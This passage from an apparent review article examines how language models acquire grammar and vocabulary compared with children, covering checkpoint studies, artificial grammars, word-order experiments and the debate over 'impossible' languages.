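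The models also passed the later tests without learning the rule. Some test sentences had two nouns of the same number, as in *the cat of the lady is hungry*, so agreement with the nearest noun gives the right verb. When the nouns differed in number, the models never scored above chance on relative clauses and barely reached chance on questions. In the third stage, the models were thus using a shortcut similar to the linear rule in the experiments on tense. A version of GPT-2 trained on much more text scored above 75% on the same sentences, so more data can help a model stop relying on the shortcut.

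The measurements of the children can miss structures they know, because the researchers who recorded them counted a structure as learned only if it occurred in a sample of about 150 utterances. A child may know how to form a relative clause but not happen to use one in the sample. Rare structures will therefore seem to come late in children, as they tend to in models, even if they are no harder to learn.

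Models and children differ more clearly in how they learn individual words. For 611 common early words, Chang and Bergen compared when their models learned each word with when children begin to say it. They counted a word as learned when its surprisal (the negative log of the probability the model gave it) had fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. A word's frequency in the training text accounted for 91–94% of the variation in when the models learned it, while its frequency in speech addressed to children accounted for 1% of the variation in when children began to say it.

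| | Models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Among the first words | *a, and, for, he, my* | *ball, daddy, dog, hi, woof* |
| Words for concrete things | No earlier than others | Earlier |
| Longer words | Earlier | Later |
| Words that occur in longer sentences | Later, in three of the four models | Later |

Predicting a word and saying it are different skills, and the models were trained on about 850 million tokens of books and encyclopedia articles rather than speech to children. A child hears roughly 19 million words in four years. Even so, the contrast is too large for these differences to explain easily. A learner that relies only on text learns *and* long before *ball*, while children can also learn *ball* from seeing one.

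This limits what any experiment with strings alone can show about children, whether a formal grammar generated the strings or people wrote them. The limit applies most to vocabulary. The order in which children learn to combine words may depend more on the structure of the language, but there is still little evidence from models about this.

### Broad distinctions in GPT-2

More recent work measures when learning starts in a way that word frequency cannot easily distort. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jasper Jian and Christopher Manning of Stanford University studied 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They compared the model's predictions after two contexts that call for different continuations, such as *the truck hadn't astounded*, which needs an object, and *the truck hadn't fallen*, which does not. A model that has learned only word frequencies makes the same prediction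 after both, so the difference between its predictions stays close to zero until it begins to distinguish the contexts.

The model began to make different distinctions at very different times:

| Distinction | Training steps before it appears |
|---|---|
| Verbs that need an object and verbs that do not | under 100 |
| Verbs such as *give* and verbs such as *go*, before *to the* | over 100 |
| Relative clauses, with verbs such as *speak with* | 950 |
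| Relative clauses, with verbs such as *give to* | 1,900 |

The last two figures are medians over verbs. The order was the same in three training runs. This order agrees with the finding that networks learn to use nearby tokens before distant ones, because in a relative clause such as *the person that they sold the land to*, the noun missing after *to* is at the other end of the clause. The model learned relative clauses for one class of verbs about a thousand steps before it learned them for another, which shows that a model does not learn relative clauses as a single rule.

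Jian and Manning acknowledge that frequency might produce the same order, since relative clauses are rarer than plain verbs with objects. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change how often each construction occurs, which takes much more work with natural text than with text generated from a grammar.

Among verbs, the model again learned broad distinctions before finer ones or at the same time. It distinguished verbs such as *give* from verbs such as *go* about 50 steps before it distinguished verbs within either class. In a second pair of classes, both distinctions appeared together. The difference between the classes peaked within the first 3,000 steps, while individual verbs continued to diverge until training ended at step 400,000.

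This resembles the broad-before-narrow order that Wang and colleagues found with nested categories. But Houghton and Kapatsinski's objection applies here too, since a learner that keeps a separate record for every verb can also seem to learn classes first. Jian and Manning included a control of this sort, which only counted the words that occur near each verb, and in it individual verbs diverged before the classes did. But other learners of this kind behave differently, so this control cannot rule them all out.

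### Word forms and word vectors in larger models

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined much larger models whose developers had released checkpoints: the Pythia family, with up to 12 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, trained on 5.9 trillion. It measured how much more probability the models gave to the right form of a word than to the wrong one, for example to *books* than to *book* after *I love*.

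In Pythia, this preference stayed flat at first and began to grow before the model had been trained on 100 million tokens. It levelled off between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, when the right form was about 30 times as probable as the wrong one. Growth began at about the same point in the smallest model examined, which has 70 million parameters, as in the largest. Consistent with this, *Language Model Behavior*, a survey by Chang and Bergen (2023), concludes that models learn syntax early in training.

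Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also tracked the vectors that represent words inside the model. In Pythia, the vectors began to move towards their final directions only after 1 billion tokens, and settled after 100 billion. The researchers conclude that models learn the forms of words before their meanings.

The second half of that conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A vector's similarity to its final state shows when it stopped changing, and it can keep changing after the model has learned what the word means. In both models, the vectors settled about a third of the way through training, at around 100 billion of 300 billion tokens in Pythia and 2 trillion of 5.9 trillion in OLMo 3. OLMo 3 had by then read about twenty times as much text. If the vectors settled when the model had learned the meanings, the two models should have needed more similar amounts of text. The timing may depend instead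 on the training schedule, which usually makes the updates smaller towards the end. A test of meaning based on the model's predictions, like the one for word forms, would give a fairer comparison.

### How an average hides stages

As with synthetic languages, studies of natural text disagree over whether models learn in stages or in parallel. Evanson and colleagues concluded that their models learned everything in parallel at different speeds, because even the tests that models mastered last began to improve within the first 300 steps. Jian and Manning found that each distinction stayed near zero before it appeared, and that different distinctions appeared at different times. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) also describes an abrupt change, in which a masked language model suddenly forms attention that follows syntactic relations as its loss drops.

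The conflict may come mostly from how learning was measured. Suppose a model learns ten constructions, and its accuracy on each jumps from 50% to 100% in a single step. The first jump comes at step 100, the second at step 200, the third at step 400, and each later one after another doubling. Average accuracy then rises by 5 points every time the number of steps doubles. If 48 models jump at slightly different times, averaging over them turns these 5-point rises into a smooth slope. Evanson and colleagues averaged in both ways, because the curves for single tests were noisy. They sorted the tests into three groups and plotted the mean of each.

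Averaging cannot explain why the late tests improved so early, because in this example accuracy does not change before the first jump. Word frequency might explain it. In the first few hundred steps, a model learns which words are common, and that alone raises accuracy on some tests and lowers it on others. The three groups contained only tests on which models ended above chance. Tests on which a preference for common forms still lowered accuracy at the end of training went into a separate group, so the remaining tests were more likely to show an early gain. Rerunning the tests with sentence pairs whose words are equally common would show how much of the early improvement came from learning grammar.

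The overall loss is an average of the same kind. The separate curves for TinyStories show that a model needs very different amounts of data to learn to use 4 and 32 tokens of context, but the overall loss follows a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. The stages are harder to see in text than in the RHM because correlations in text fade gradually instead of in steps. Researchers who want to find stages in a large language model therefore have to choose a particular construction or context length before they look at the curve.

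## Artificial languages closer to natural ones

Researchers who use ordinary text lose most of the control they have over text generated from a grammar. Some try to keep that control while adding properties of natural language that simple grammars lack. Others start with real text and change it according to rules.

### What simple grammars leave out

The linguist Stuart Shieber showed in 1985 that Swiss German has a construction that no context-free grammar can handle. In English words, it looks like this:

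```
English order:       we helped Hans paint the house
Swiss German order:  we Hans the house helped paint
```

*Hans* belongs with *helped* and *the house* with *paint*, so the two links cross. When *helped* arrives, a stack has *the house* on top, but the verb must be matched with *Hans*, which is underneath. Crossing links could also cause the kind of learner that Cagnetta and Wyart describe to fail. It finds hidden symbols by grouping neighbouring tokens, so it would miss a phrase whose parts are separated by other words.

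Simple grammars usually lack several other properties too:

| Property | Example | How it could change learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | *houses* can be a noun or a verb | The learner needs more context before it can group words |
| Skewed word frequencies | *the* is far more common than *lollipop* | Rules about rare words come much later than rules about common ones |
| Agreement | *the keys to the cabinet are* | The learner gets extra evidence about the tree |
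| Meaning and reference | dogs bark and cats do not | Words predict each other for reasons other than syntax |
| Uneven depth | in *dogs chase dogs*, the object is deeper in the tree than the subject | The learner cannot recover the tree one complete level at a time |

Meaning is the hardest of these features to add to an artificial language. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) used a language of logical formulas, each of which is either true or false. Networks trained only on strings from this language learned to evaluate the formulas, at least when the training data could equate any formula with itself and put the two sides of an equation in either order. But each formula means the same thing wherever it occurs, unlike a word such as *she*, which refers to different people in different sentences.

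### A grammar fitted to English

The very large grammar in *Transparency at the Source* has realistic word frequencies and a known distribution. Jaap Jumelet and Willem Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam built it from 500,000 book sentences that a parser had already labelled with trees. They used a method that repeatedly splits hidden symbols into more specialized ones, and merges them again if the split does not make the sentences considerably more probable. Simply counting the rules in the trees would have produced a grammar in which cats are as likely to bark as dogs. The method turned 96 hidden symbols into 718 and produced 2.5 million rules, almost nine-tenths of which only generate words.

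Jumelet and Zuidema used the grammar to generate 97 million tokens of training text. In natural languages, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, a pattern called Zipf's law. The generated text followed this law almost exactly as the original sentences did, but its sentences tended to be shorter.

Because the researchers knew the grammar, they could compute the lowest possible loss both for predicting the next word and for filling in a masked one. How close a network came to its minimum depended strongly on its design and on which task it was trained for. Nobody could make this comparison on real English, because the two tasks have different minimums and both are unknown. But the grammar is still context-free, so it has no general way to produce crossing links. It also generates each sentence independently, so its text has no continuing topic.

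### Word orders and crossing links

Researchers can also write grammars from scratch to test whether networks learn common word orders more easily than rare ones. *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (White and Cotterell, 2021) uses a PCFG with six switches, each of which reverses the order within one kind of phrase. One switch changes *eats the mouse* to *the mouse eats*. The switches give 64 languages. Each has the same 100,000 sentences of mostly invented words in a different order, so only word order could explain a consistent difference in how easily networks learn them.

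LSTMs did about equally well on all 64 languages. Transformers did better on some than on others, but they did best with object–verb–subject order, which very few human languages use.

In *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) added crossing links. They built 32 languages with either subject–object–verb or verb–object–subject order, the only two orders in which linguists have found such links. They trained small networks on sentences of three to eight tokens, including the simplest crossing sentences, and tested them on longer ones. Some networks had one of the two kinds of trainable stack that DuSell and Cotterell used.

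The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token. A perplexity of 33 means that the network's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 33 equally likely tokens. The middle column is for crossing sentences that have an added relative clause.

| Network | Short sentences | Crossing, with relative clause | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 33.4 | 377 | 383 |
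| Simple recurrent, simpler stack | 33.3 | 299 | 286 |
| LSTM | 33.5 | 277 | 344 |
| LSTM, simpler stack | 33.5 | 364 | 482 |
| Transformer | 33.3 | 287 | 316 |
| Transformer, simpler stack | 33.3 | 290 | 321 |

All the networks learned the short sentences about equally well, and all did far worse on the longer crossing ones. Adding a stack helped only the simple recurrent network. In every type of network, the more powerful of the two stacks did worse on average than the simpler one.

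El-Naggar and colleagues then checked whether networks did better on word orders that are more common in the world's languages. The simple recurrent network with the simpler stack did better on common orders in all seven tests. On the four tests designed around crossing links, transformers tended to do better on rarer orders. The researchers suggest that limited memory may help a learner generalize and favour common orders, an idea similar to Elman's "starting small". Their results give only mixed support for this, because the simple recurrent network without a stack has even less memory but had a higher average perplexity. They acknowledge that results varied a good deal between random starts, which could account for some of the differences.

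### Writing a language or altering one

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether *books three the interesting* is harder to learn than *the three interesting books*. In a grammar written from scratch, this requires changing one rule:

```
NP → Determiner Number Adjective Noun
NP → Noun Number Determiner Adjective
```

The researcher can then measure exactly how far a network is from perfect on each language. But every noun phrase in these languages will follow the rule, whereas real English has exceptions such as *a beautiful five days*.

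The alternative is to reorder the words within noun phrases in real text. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, used a parser to find the phrases in English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese text, then put them into each of five fixed orders, two of which no known language uses. GPT-2 small had a lower perplexity on all five than on the original text, though many of the differences could have been due to chance. In English, perplexity was lower even when the fixed order was the usual English one, so an unfamiliar order cannot explain the result. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues suggest that fixing the order made the text more predictable by removing exceptions. Nobody can subtract this effect exactly, because the entropy of the original text is unknown.

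The five altered versions are easier to compare because they all have a fixed order. Perplexity did not differ significantly between orders that languages use and orders that no language uses. A second test measured how often networks gave a higher probability to a sentence in their own training order than to the same sentence in the other order. Networks trained on the original text did this more reliably than networks trained on either of the two orders that no language uses.

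An altered corpus can also keep too much of the original language. *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages* (2019) rearranged subjects, verbs and objects in parsed English and found that recurrent networks did best with the English order. White and Cotterell object that the word order within phrases was still English. Since some word orders tend to occur together in the world's languages, a network may do best when the order of subject, verb and object matches the order within phrases.

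Parsing errors also cause some phrases to be reordered incorrectly. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) reversed one kind of phrase at a time in English and Japanese. For example, languages that put the verb before the object usually put prepositions before nouns, so the researchers made a version of English in which *in the house* became *the house in*. In samples they checked by hand, 59% to 96% of the English swaps were correct, depending on the kind of phrase.

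By the end of training, perplexity was significantly worse on the altered text in only one of ten cases. Averaged over training, however, networks trained on the original language were better in all ten cases at choosing the right order in pairs of sentences. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the altered text could explain some or all of this difference. They also treat 12 checkpoints from the same run as separate observations in their statistical tests, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

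### "Impossible" languages

Chomsky and others have argued that language models can learn languages no human could learn as easily as they learn human ones, and therefore reveal nothing about human language. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the first part of this argument by training GPT-2 small on altered versions of English. The examples below use whole words, although most of the alterations moved tokens:

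| Alteration | *he cleans his very messy desk* becomes |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle, different for every sentence | messy his he desk cleans very |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | very he desk his messy cleans |
| Words in odd positions first, then the rest | he his messy cleans very desk |
| Reversal | desk messy very his cleans he |
| Counting: verb ending moved four words to the right | he clean his very messy desk S |

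The researchers trained five networks on each language. Perplexity was lowest for unaltered English, slightly higher for the languages with reversal or counting, higher still for fixed shuffles, and highest for random shuffles. For the verb endings alone, however, the networks' predictions were better when the ending came directly after the verb than when it came four words later.

The random shuffle is a poor test of learning because it makes the language less predictable. Six different words can come in 720 orders, so shuffling can add up to ln 720 = 6.58 nats of entropy to a six-word sentence, and no learner could avoid the resulting increase in loss. Reversal and fixed shuffles can be undone, so they leave the entropy of a sentence unchanged. Any increase in loss is then an increase in KL divergence, which can be measured without knowing the entropy of English.

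A higher loss on a shuffled language doesn't show that a network shares a human bias. The loss may be higher because a fixed shuffle depends on the length of the sentence, which a network reading from left to right doesn't know until the end. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers, 2025) makes a broader form of this objection, arguing that the languages that were harder for networks to learn are simply more complex or random.

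### Counting words or finding phrases

The counting language is a more interesting case because linguists have long held that human grammars do not count words. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that the experiment compared the wrong rules. In the control language, the ending comes directly after the verb, so the experiment compares a distant ending with an adjacent one. Linguists' claim is that people find it easier to learn a distant link that depends on phrases than one that depends on counting. Hunter proposes a comparison like this:

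```
Four words after the verb:  he clean the bookshelf with glee S
After the object:           he clean the bookshelf S with glee

Four words after the verb:  he clean it with a big S red broom
After the object:           he clean it S with a big red broom
```

Both endings can be some distance from the verb, but only the second rule requires the learner to find the end of a phrase. The original control does not test this, because English's agreement and question rules, which do depend on phrases, are the same in both languages. Hunter's objection is convincing, but it does not show whether networks would find counting harder in the comparison he proposes.

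Hunter notes that finding the end of every object automatically in real text would be difficult. With a grammar written from scratch, the experimenter already knows where each phrase ends. The experimenter could also give the objects an average length of four words, so that neither rule had the advantage of a shorter average distance.

### Replications and larger models

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues repeated the shuffling and reversal experiments in 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences. In 11 languages, the original had a lower average perplexity than every altered version at every checkpoint. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found no general preference for human languages. They compared nine languages with six altered versions of each,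 and the original was easier in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance.

The two studies agree more than these totals suggest. When Ziv and colleagues swapped neighbouring tokens, the original was easier in eight of nine languages, but it was easier in only two of nine for full reversal and for swapping the first and third words. Kallini and colleagues had already found that reversal makes little difference, and counting only which curve is lower gives a tiny difference as much weight as a large one.

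The studies also differed in their text, their training settings and how they divided words into tokens. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that such choices could reverse some results, but argue that a sound test of human-like bias should not be so fragile. Their reported computing time suggests that they trained only one network on each dataset, so they could not separate small differences from the effect of random starting weights.

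Both studies found that perplexity does not separate human languages as a group from altered ones. In experiments by Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, for example, Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, asked whether larger models find altered English any harder. They fine-tuned models that had already learned ordinary language from large amounts of text. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on the altered text than on its control:

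| Model | Parameters | Odd positions first | Counting | Random shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | 30.3% | 32.9% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 17.0% | 14.5% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 15.0% | 13.2% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 13.3% | 2.2% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 10.1% | 1.2% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, and so can learn altered languages that preserve meaning. But size cannot explain the whole pattern. On the counting language, the gap was more than six times as large for the 1-billion-parameter Llama as for a Qwen model half its size, and the two families differ in their earlier training and in how they divide text into tokens. Within each family, larger models had only modestly smaller gaps on the first two alterations. Since all the models already knew English, the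 experiment shows how well they adapt to an altered language, not whether they could learn one from scratch.

### From networks to people

Bowers argues that learning even some impossible languages disqualifies language models as adequate models of human learning. This assumes that people could not learn those languages. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026), who also worked on the experiments of Kallini and colleagues, cite a 2003 study in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. By Bowers's standard, those people would not be adequate models of human learning either.

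The usual reply is that people learn such rules differently. Hunter allows that people might learn to count words in a simple experiment using mental abilities other than language. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) cites evidence that the brain's language networks become progressively less active when people process impossible structures. If this reply is right, learning speed alone cannot settle the question for neural networks either, and researchers need to look inside them. Kallini and colleagues did so and found that the networks tracked agreement in much the same way whether the verb ending was next to the verb or four words away.

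Xu and colleagues make a more limited argument that does not require networks to resemble people. Transformers also work well on images and protein sequences, so their design is not specific to language. If they still learn common word orders more easily, a learner can have that preference without a bias specific to language. This is a sound argument about what is possible, but children might still have such a bias. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky acknowledge in *Injecting structural hints* that artificial learners can suggest hypotheses about people but cannot prove them.

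There is at least some human evidence on word order. Xu and colleagues cite experiments with small artificial languages in which adults and children favoured consistent orders, such as putting both numbers and adjectives before the noun. Even people whose own language puts one before the noun and the other after it had this preference. The networks' preference for the original English and Japanese orders is consistent with these results, but the networks learned from 100 million words of real text, so the two kinds of experiment are hard to compare directly.

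None of these network studies taught its languages to people. A small grammar would make this possible, as Reber's automaton did. Hunter's two rules would suit a joint experiment in which people and untrained networks learned from the same sentences, and researchers counted how many examples each needed to place the verb ending correctly in new ones. If people needed more examples for the counting rule than for the other, but networks did not, this would be much better evidence of a difference in bias than the existing perplexity comparisons.
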